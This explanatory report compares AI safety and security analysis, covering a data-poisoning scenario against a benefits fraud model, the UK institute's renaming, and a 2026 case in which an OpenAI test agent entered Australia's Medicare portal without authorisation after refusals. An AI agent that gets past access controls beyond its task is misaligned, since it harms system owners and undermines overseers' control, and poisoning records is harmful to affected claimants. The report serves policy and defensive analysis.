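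The attack in this experiment was designed only to cause errors, but it still widened the gap in the undefended model by almost 5 points. Adversarial training prevented most of that increase but barely changed the gap that existed without an attack. The gap among high earners grew by 5 points, but this is weak evidence of a side effect because that gap varied by 4 to 5 points between runs and grew by less than 1 point in a small neural network.

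The fairness limit halved the gap in positive predictions between men and women, mostly by reducing positive predictions for men. Compared with adversarial training alone, the share of men with a positive prediction fell by 8.39 points and the share of women rose by 0.95. Among actual high earners, the share correctly identified fell by 15.75 points for men and rose by 4.54 points for women. If a positive prediction meant a loan, the gap would narrow mostly because men who qualified were refused. Rivas and Frank therefore recommend looking at each group's rates as well as the gap.

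The attack also isn't very realistic, because the six numerical fields it could alter include a statistical weight that census officials assign and no applicant controls. An agency could learn more by repeating the comparison with its own data and allowing only changes that claimants can make.

### Joining the two analyses

Engineers use the term security-informed safety for a hazard analysis that includes attacks among the causes of harm. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) recommends this approach for AI. The text that appeared online in June 2026 is evidently a reissue, since its title page is still dated 7 March 2023 and its bibliography stops in that year.

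Khlaaf argues that threat modelling alone is a poor way to find the harm a system does. Because a threat can lead to a hazard or count as one, she includes the threat model in a larger safety assessment, where hazard analysts can use it to find causes they might otherwise overlook. For each hazard, the assessors record what triggers it, which part of the system it involves, who is exposed, and which protected characteristics, such as race or disability, are relevant. They rate its severity and likelihood, propose a remedy, and rate it again, repeating this until no undesirable risk remains.

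The likelihood rating is the weakest part of this analysis. Khlaaf calls the probability of failure in AI systems an open problem, and her paper doesn't cover methods for estimating it. A rating such as "occasional" is even harder to justify when a determined attacker causes the failure, so the agency could estimate the expected harm from ordinary errors separately from the worst-case harm from attacks.

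*AI Security Map* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) lists connections that could help link attacks to internal harms. It separates properties that an AI system should have, such as integrity and fair output, from effects on people and society. An analyst can use its tables to trace how poisoning damages integrity, how loss of integrity can bias the output, and how biased output can deprive people of "job or life opportunities". The map also lists bias in the training data as a cause of biased output, so an analyst tracing a lost opportunity back to its causes will find both an attack and an internal fault.

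The map lacks the link a benefits agency needs most, between biased output and financial harm to people who don't use AI. Kato and colleagues call these people non-consumers, and they list unfair treatment only for consumers, who do use it. A tenant who has never seen the agency's software is a non-consumer. For her, the map links biased output to psychological harm but attributes financial harm to safety failures, cyber attacks and disinformation. The agency would have to add the missing link itself and, because the map doesn't quantify effects, work out how serious each one is.

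### From a planted record to a missed rent payment

A fraud ring plans to file false claims in the names of invented tenants with regular wages. Towns send the results of their fraud investigations to the agency through an online account with a weak password. The ring uses this account to plant records showing that regular earners' claims were valid and irregular earners' claims were false. It targets irregular earners only to keep the overall number of fraud cases looking normal.

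The threat model covers the ring's motive, the account and the planted records. A team using only the threat model might give the archive low priority, because it contains only closed cases and thieves would gain little from stealing them. The hazard analyst, using STPA or a similar method, lists a family's inability to pay its rent as a loss and traces it back to a model that scores irregular earners too high. She already knows that the agency's lopsided past investigations are one cause. She learns from the threat model that planted records are another, so she can tell the security team that the archive deserves much better protection.

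The two analysts can then compare remedies by the causes they address. A stronger password and a check on unusual uploads would stop the ring but do nothing about the old bias. A gap check on randomly selected claims would catch the effect of either cause but wouldn't show which one was responsible. Paying verified tenants while a caseworker reviews the file would limit the damage whatever the cause.

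The joined analysis also changes what happens after the agency discovers the attack. If the poisoned model has the error rates in the earlier test and runs for three months, the agency wrongly holds about 3,500 claims from irregular earners, compared with 2,000 under the old model. A security team that rescored the claims with a clean model could identify the additional 1,500 or so and compensate those tenants. The hazard analyst would point out that the other 2,000 missed their rent too. To find any of these tenants, the agency must have kept a record of which model version scored each claim, and neither analyst would necessarily have asked for one working alone.

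This analysis takes time. Kato and colleagues list 19 ways in which an AI system can lose a desirable property and 36 effects on people and society, which makes 684 possible pairs. At ten minutes a pair, an analyst would need 114 hours, or about three working weeks. Khlaaf also wants a separate assessment for each use of a general-purpose model, with experts in policy, safety, security, engineering and law. The agency could cut the 684 pairs to 76, or less than two days' work, by starting with the four effects it considers worst, but it would then miss any attack that leads only to effects it ranked lower.

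Joining the analyses also creates new risks. To measure gaps, the agency needs to know who belongs to which group, and a thief might want those records. More people will also read a document that explains how to attack the system. The agency can reduce both risks by keeping the group data separate from the claims and by telling the hazard analyst the consequences of each attack but not the technical details. She would still need to hear about every new attack, and the security team would need to hear about every change to the payment rules, because either could make the joined analysis out of date.

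## The UK AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

An organisation can combine its analyses of internal harms and external attacks only if someone is responsible for each. In February 2025, the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its job, leaving the problem of unfair AI decisions to others. This supports an objection to separating the two concerns, which is that a government can drop one while keeping the other once they have different names.

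### What the government announced

The government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced AI models. The founding plan defined safety broadly as preventing harm, whether deliberate or accidental, and whether physical, psychological, social or economic. The plan also covered bias and discrimination.

On 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), the government said the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Its examples were using AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the British interior ministry. The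 institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, bias can't have been a large part of the work, regardless of what was in the founding plan, and the new name mostly described what the institute was already doing.

"Security" here refers mainly to the threat from people who use AI to attack somebody else, rather than to protecting an AI system against external attack. A criminal who defrauds pensioners with a polite letter written by a chatbot, for example, has not changed or disabled the chatbot, or extracted anything secret from it. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) told Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, that risks might also come "from the models themselves", without any malicious user.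 The institute therefore still studies some harms that require no attacker.

The institute's later work confirms that the government excluded only some internal harms. The research agenda it published in May 2025 covers cyber-attacks, dangerous science and crime, but also AI systems that escape human control or manipulate people. In December 2025, it reported that about a third of the British people it surveyed had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year. However, the excluded harms are the ones that matter most to someone whose benefit an agency has wrongly stopped.

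The United States made a similar change in June 2025, when the Department of Commerce renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department told the centre to help write voluntary security standards and to test models for demonstrable risks, such as help with cyber-attacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The centre would also compare American and foreign systems, look for backdoors (hidden ways to control a system) in those of adversaries, and resist foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome. Looking for backdoors is closer to defending against external attacks than anything in the British announcement.

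The department's list of tasks did not include discrimination, although NIST's risk management framework still had a separate heading for fairness. Listing a concern separately evidently does not ensure that a particular office will work on it.

### Where responsibility for bias went

Kyle told Onwurah that his department was dealing with bias in other ways, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funded ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems, and work on AI assurance, meaning methods for checking that a system is trustworthy. In a later answer to Parliament, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government said that it "ran" the challenge with its innovation agency and two regulators, and that the challenge had helped those regulators develop their guidance. That guidance may be useful for years, but the challenge has ended and can't investigate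 an agency's decisions.

The objection has some merit because the government removed bias from the remit of a permanent institute and cited a temporary programme as one of the replacements.

Separate names make it easier to drop a concern deliberately, but also easier to notice when someone has. When the institute's work was all called safety, it could neglect bias without anyone having to announce it. Once Kyle separated security from concerns such as bias, he had to say what the institute would not cover and tell a parliamentary committee who would deal with it. Members of Parliament could then check whether anyone did.

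The AI Now Institute objected to the turn towards defence in its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, arguing that advanced models have cyber vulnerabilities that could themselves threaten national security. Lord Chris Holmes called the new name "not helpful" to public trust in his *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026), a briefing for legislation he was promoting. He was more worried about redress for people affected by AI decisions, which he described as limited, unclear and in some cases non-existent.

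### The case for a specialised institute

A narrower institute may do its remaining job better, because testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen takes biologists and access to secret information. The institute would have been a poor choice to supervise a benefits agency even if bias had stayed in its remit, because it tests general-purpose models rather than individual agencies' records and payment rules.

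On this view, existing regulators are responsible for dealing with wrongful decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces equality law, and others supervise particular sectors, such as finance. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, made this argument to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026, saying that existing law already covered decisions made with AI and that the institute complemented the regulators. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the ICO told the committee that the privacy problems were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

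The law had just become more permissive. Before the Data (Use and Access) Act of June 2025, British organisations could let software alone make significant decisions about people only in a few circumstances. The Act allows this in most cases that don't involve sensitive data, such as health records. The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let them respond to it and give them access to a human who can reconsider it. In the same month, the ICO promised a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, and closer scrutiny of their use in recruitment and public services. People's protection now depends more on whether these safeguards work, and therefore on whether the ICO checks them.

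Regulators described their difficulties to the committee on 4 February 2026. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 British regulators have responsibilities relating to AI but none is dedicated to it. The EHRC's budget had been frozen. Enforcement was mostly reactive, and the regulators could not require organisations to get approval before using a system. They still preferred regulation by sector, with more money and closer cooperation, to a single new body.

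Regulators can cooperate when a product is prominent enough. When Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in Britain, the competition regulator said that the company had changed its terms to make them fairer to consumers. The ICO and the regulators for finance and communications also issued statements, as the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports. But these measures protect people who choose to use an AI product, not benefit claimants whose claims are scored by software.

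Suppose the invented housing-benefit agency were British and held up a valid claim from a tenant with irregular wages. She could complain to the ICO, but the agency would answer that the software doesn't decide alone, because a caseworker looks at every file it holds up. To use the Equality Act, she would have to show that the gap between groups mainly affects a group the Act protects, such as women. She might need a freedom of information request to get any figures, as with the real British welfare fraud model.

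Benefits also have no sector regulator that could inspect the agency as the financial regulator inspects a lender. The tenant can dispute her own case, but even if she wins and gets her money, the agency goes on wrongly holding claims from people like her.

### What the Joint Committee concluded

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* in September 2026, after an inquiry that began in July 2025 and received more than 70 written submissions. The committee called the law "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some of the harm, but none coordinates the others, so people who are harmed can have no way to obtain redress. The committee credited the government with reducing some risks, "especially around national security".

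The objection predicts this imbalance, but the new name probably didn't cause it. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in July 2024, while the institute still had "safety" in its name, the government promised legislation only for developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". Such a law might never have applied to a benefits agency's scoring model. More than two years later, the government had not introduced even that bill.

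The committee attributed the gaps mainly to timing. Most of the relevant law applies when an organisation starts using an AI system. Responsibility therefore falls on the user, who may know little about how the developer built the system, and regulators can neither test a system before its release nor block it. A minister had reassured the Commons in May 2026 that rules apply to AI "at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief, but the committee considered that arrangement a large part of the problem.

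The committee's most useful recommendation for the tenant is that the government make clear in the data protection rules that merely having a "human in the loop" is not enough, and that people must receive enough information to challenge an automated decision effectively. The agency could then no longer dismiss a challenge by pointing to a caseworker who approves every score.

The committee made 20 recommendations. It called for an AI Bill with stricter duties for riskier systems, prior approval for those that pose a high risk to human rights, and checks by everyone in the supply chain, including developers. A new independent body would take complaints, test systems and order their withdrawal. It could also order remedies in individual cases without prohibitive costs to the person affected.

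The committee also recommended giving the AI Security Institute a basis in law and requiring developers of powerful models to submit new ones for testing. It would therefore accept one body for dangerous models and another for harm to people's rights, if both had legal powers. This arrangement answers the objection better than putting bias back into the institute's remit, because the institute has no authority over benefits agencies and relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily.

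Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), lawyers from the British firm Brabners, doubt in *AI & Human Rights* that one regulator could work for every sector. They warn that a central body could lack specialist knowledge of fields as different as healthcare and legal services. This is a good reason to let medical regulators judge medical software. The objection is weaker for benefits, which have no specialist regulator for a central body to displace.

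The institute's narrower remit has not brought it stronger powers either. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by another parliamentary committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, examines the most advanced models. The gaps it lists include no statutory powers to obtain access to models, no mandatory incident reporting, and no power to stop dangerous activity. Specialisation may have improved the institute's tests, but the institute still can't require companies to undergo them.

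A government spokesperson responded to the human rights report by calling the institute the best-resourced of its kind in the world, according to MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*. The committee had asked mainly about discrimination, privacy and redress, and the government had told the institute not to focus on discrimination.

The Society for Computers & Law reports that, in its formal response, the government did not commit to an AI Bill, a statutory oversight body or a legal basis for the institute. The government said it would keep the present framework under review. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* describes a joint letter in which the campaign group and others complained to the prime minister about the continued lack of regulation based on human rights.

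## The Medicare portal breach: one operator's internal failure, another's external attack

A government that gives AI safety to one office and cyber security to another has to decide which office deals with an AI agent that breaks into a website without being told to. Agents are AI models that work through a task on their own, for example by searching the web and running programs. In September 2026, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, told the Australian government that one of its agents had got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a review. Its *Terms of Reference* uses language from both fields, describing a model "undertaking mis-aligned activity during an internet research task, resulting in a cyber incident". Developers call an AI system misaligned when it does things the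 people in charge of it did not intend.

### What the agent reached and who knew

The task was harmless. According to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria. The test was internal and used an unreleased model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal, which the federal agency Services Australia runs.

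Early on 19 June Canberra time (18 June in the United States), the agent got into the portal without an account or password. It read internal files and settings, retrieved non-public statistics that contained only totals, not individual patient records, and saved a small test file on the server. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. But Dinheiro Vivo reports that the agent viewed credentials, and the government has not published the findings that might show which account is correct.

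OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, while reviewing billions of its agents' training and test runs, and told Services Australia on 10 September. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts the whole delay at 84 days. OpenAI was unaware of the intrusion for the first 54 days. In ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, it explained that it waited another 30 days to tell the agency because it was "validating and investigating the facts".

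The government did not act quickly either. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, and staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it only nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September.

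On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. He said that staff had contacted their technical counterparts because they saw the breach as a "technical situation", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The company had since concluded that it should notify people even with only partial information. Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents.

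The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November but withheld the full report. Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor.

### Services Australia's analysis

The portal publishes statistics and the agent was looking for them, so neither is an AI decision system. But Services Australia also runs Centrelink, which pays welfare benefits, and an intruder there could reach records that people's payments depend on.

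To the agency, the incident looked like an external attack. Something from outside had got past its controls, read internal files and written to its server. The security team checked the vulnerability, investigated, and began to close it, as it would have done for a human intruder.

A threat model is less useful if it covers only human intruders. An agent researching spending on medicines had an obvious reason to look at the portal, but an analyst thinking of thieves would probably give it a low priority, because it is full of aggregate statistics that nobody can sell. The threat model would have had to include a visitor that has a legitimate question and keeps trying other routes after a refusal.

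Australian guidance makes it easy to overlook another company's AI agent running without any malicious purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, advises organisations to make one executive accountable for the risks from "malicious actors using AI" and from the organisation's own use of AI. Such an agent fits neither category. The national audit office, the ANAO, also wrote about "malicious cyber actors" in its audit of how Services Australia and another agency manage cyber incidents. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reports that the auditors found both agencies' arrangements only "partly effective".

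The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory* for government bodies is more useful here because it starts from weaknesses. It warns that advanced AI makes known vulnerabilities and legacy systems more dangerous, and the Medicare portal was an old system, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). An agency can repair or retire its old systems without predicting who will try to get into them.

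### OpenAI's analysis

For OpenAI, the breach was an internal failure, because its own system did the damage and nobody had attacked the company. The July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face was also an internal failure for OpenAI, which called its models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

A hazard analysis could have started from the loss, which is that an outside organisation no longer controls who reads or changes its files. The hazard is an agent with internet access that carries on after a refusal. The analyst could then have listed several unsafe control actions: the agent sends commands to a server without its owner's authorisation; staff run a model with reduced safeguards on the open internet without watching it; nobody stops the run; and the company waits a month after discovering the intrusion before telling the owner. A test that scores only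 the agent's final answer would miss all of these and might count the run as a success.

Testing beforehand might not have revealed the problem. If one run in ten million ended in a break-in, a trial of 100,000 runs would have about a 1 per cent chance of including any, but a billion runs would produce about 100. A developer with complete logs can at least estimate such a rate afterwards and use it to calculate an expected harm.

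Services Australia has no such logs, and a worst-case calculation suits its purposes better. An agent that looks for another way in after each refusal tests the defences one after another, as a determined attacker would. Services Australia therefore can't assume that its layers of protection will fail independently, even though the agent isn't malicious.

| | Services Australia | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
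| System under analysis | The portal, its server and the staff who maintain them | The agent, its test environment and the staff who run the tests |
| Source of the trouble | Outside the system | Inside the system |
| Loss to list beforehand | An outsider reads or changes files on the server | The agent enters computers that belong to somebody else |
| Circumstance to foresee | A visitor without malice keeps trying after a refusal | The answer to a research question is in files that are not public |
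| Available measures | Repair or retire old systems, look for unusual requests, read warnings promptly | Limit what the agent can send, pause it after a refusal, watch runs live, warn the owner |

### Where definitions based on intention fail

No human is known to have intended the breach, which is a problem for definitions that depend on intention. Under Lin and colleagues' definition of security, which covers only intentional attacks, the portal's security did not fail, even though an outsider got in without a password. Under Habli's rule, the breach is an accident for both organisations, which is reasonable for OpenAI but would give Services Australia's security team no reason to get involved. Even defining an external attack as a deliberate act by an outsider covers the breach only if software can act deliberately. An analyst can avoid that question by asking whether the action got past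 a control the system's owner had set up.

The directional definition that Zhao takes from Bloomfield and Rushby works better. It makes the breach a safety problem for OpenAI, whose system harmed its environment, and a security problem for Services Australia, whose system was harmed by its environment. But it can't be applied until somebody specifies which system they mean.

Intention may also matter in criminal law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, but no court has considered the question. The federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. In the United States, 15 Republican state attorneys general warned OpenAI that its systems' break-ins at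 other companies might have been illegal (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The Australian review suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it by failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm done by an AI model it was responsible for developing. Prosecutors would then need to examine the company's precautions instead of looking for someone who intended the model to break in.

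### Drawing the boundary

A safety analysis should therefore begin by stating whose system it covers and where that system ends. The boundary determines which causes the analyst looks for. If OpenAI had drawn it around the model alone, the analysis would not have had to cover the internet connection or the monitoring. A sensible rule is to include whatever the organisation can change. OpenAI can change its test environment and its procedures for warning people, but not the Medicare portal.

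The list of losses needs to reach further than the boundary. OpenAI doesn't control the portal, but its agent can still do harm there.

Suppose a university's research agent is looking for average rents and gets into the invented housing-benefit agency's claims system. To check whether it can write to the database, it changes the rent on one claim, and the agency stops that tenant's payment. The university could see from its logs which claim the agent changed, but the agency would see only a wrong figure and would probably blame the tenant. She can get her money back quickly only if the university tells the agency what happened.

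The main reason for a duty to notify is that the developer often has the evidence, while the people who can repair the damage work for another operator. In a post about other incidents that summer, OpenAI had promised to "establish clearer incident-notification and escalation processes", but Services Australia did not get a prompt warning.

Any such duty has to specify when it begins. If it begins when the developer discovers an intrusion, it would have covered only 30 of the 84 days, and a company could postpone its obligations by not looking. It therefore needs to include a duty to monitor. Kwon told the committee that an alarm now goes off when a model under test uses the internet in a way it should not, and that this had allowed OpenAI to warn the government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours.

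The rule also has to specify who should receive the report. An inbox for tip-offs suits a researcher reporting a security hole, but OpenAI was reporting that its own system had already gone through one. The European Union requires developers of general-purpose AI models to report serious incidents, and according to Fortune (2026), the European Commission had received a report from OpenAI about its agents' use of a German wiki. But the website's owner needs to be told as well as the regulator. Fortune found no American law that required OpenAI to disclose incidents of this kind.

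OpenAI could have sent Services Australia a short warning in August and the details later, which would have let the agency start checking the portal a month earlier. OpenAI had some reason for wanting to establish the facts first, because some early warnings turn out to be wrong and each one takes up a security team's time.

Australia has not yet settled these questions. The third recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no duty to report and sets no start date. The government plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it quickly. HeadTopics reports that companies that notify in time can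 expect some protection from penalties.

### The dispute between safety researchers and security practitioners

AI safety researchers and security practitioners were already arguing about incidents of this kind when the Medicare breach became public. In *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds*, Booth (2026) describes a clash over how to keep AI under control and who decides whether it is safe. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan set out both positions in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in AI as Normal Technology.

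Safety researchers mostly see a failure of alignment. They expect such failures to get worse, because agents may learn to reason covertly and will be able to do more damage as they become more capable. Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), an interview about the summer's earlier incidents, supports them on one point, that even leading companies can't guarantee alignment in every situation. The Medicare case strengthens their argument in one respect, because a company can keep many tests off the internet, but this agent needed the web to do its job. Much therefore depended on what it did after a refusal.

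Security practitioners mostly see companies that neglected basic precautions, and Kwon himself called the Medicare breach "not super-sophisticated". The practitioners' best argument is that precautions work whatever the intruder's motive. A perfectly aligned OpenAI agent would have left the portal alone, but a criminal or another company's agent could still have used the hole. In *Secure What Is Already Here*, Lee (2026) complains that a September briefing for US senators on the dangers of AI included nobody from cyber security or incident response. He wants less talk of doom and more attention to systems already in use.

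Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the practitioners that OpenAI did not control its agents adequately, and think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. But they don't think thirty-year-old security techniques will be enough for more capable agents. They want research into better controls, usable tools, and companies organised so that staff use them. They would also make companies liable for what their agents do.

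This seems the best reading of the Medicare case as well. Watching the agent live and limiting what it could send are ordinary security measures that might have stopped it even if it was poorly aligned. But the New South Wales case suggests that an alarm can warn quickly without preventing the intrusion. Better control at OpenAI would protect more than a hundred organisations from its agents, while better defences at Services Australia would protect only that agency, though from every intruder.

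In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, a later essay from AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan criticise the security side for having no culture of modelling systemic or catastrophic risks. They argue that markets keep losses from everyday attacks manageable but underprice rare disasters. The Medicare breach shows how a larger pattern can escape notice. Services Australia, looking only at its own portal, could record a minor incident, and each of the other organisations might do the same. Only OpenAI had the logs needed to see that the incidents were connected.
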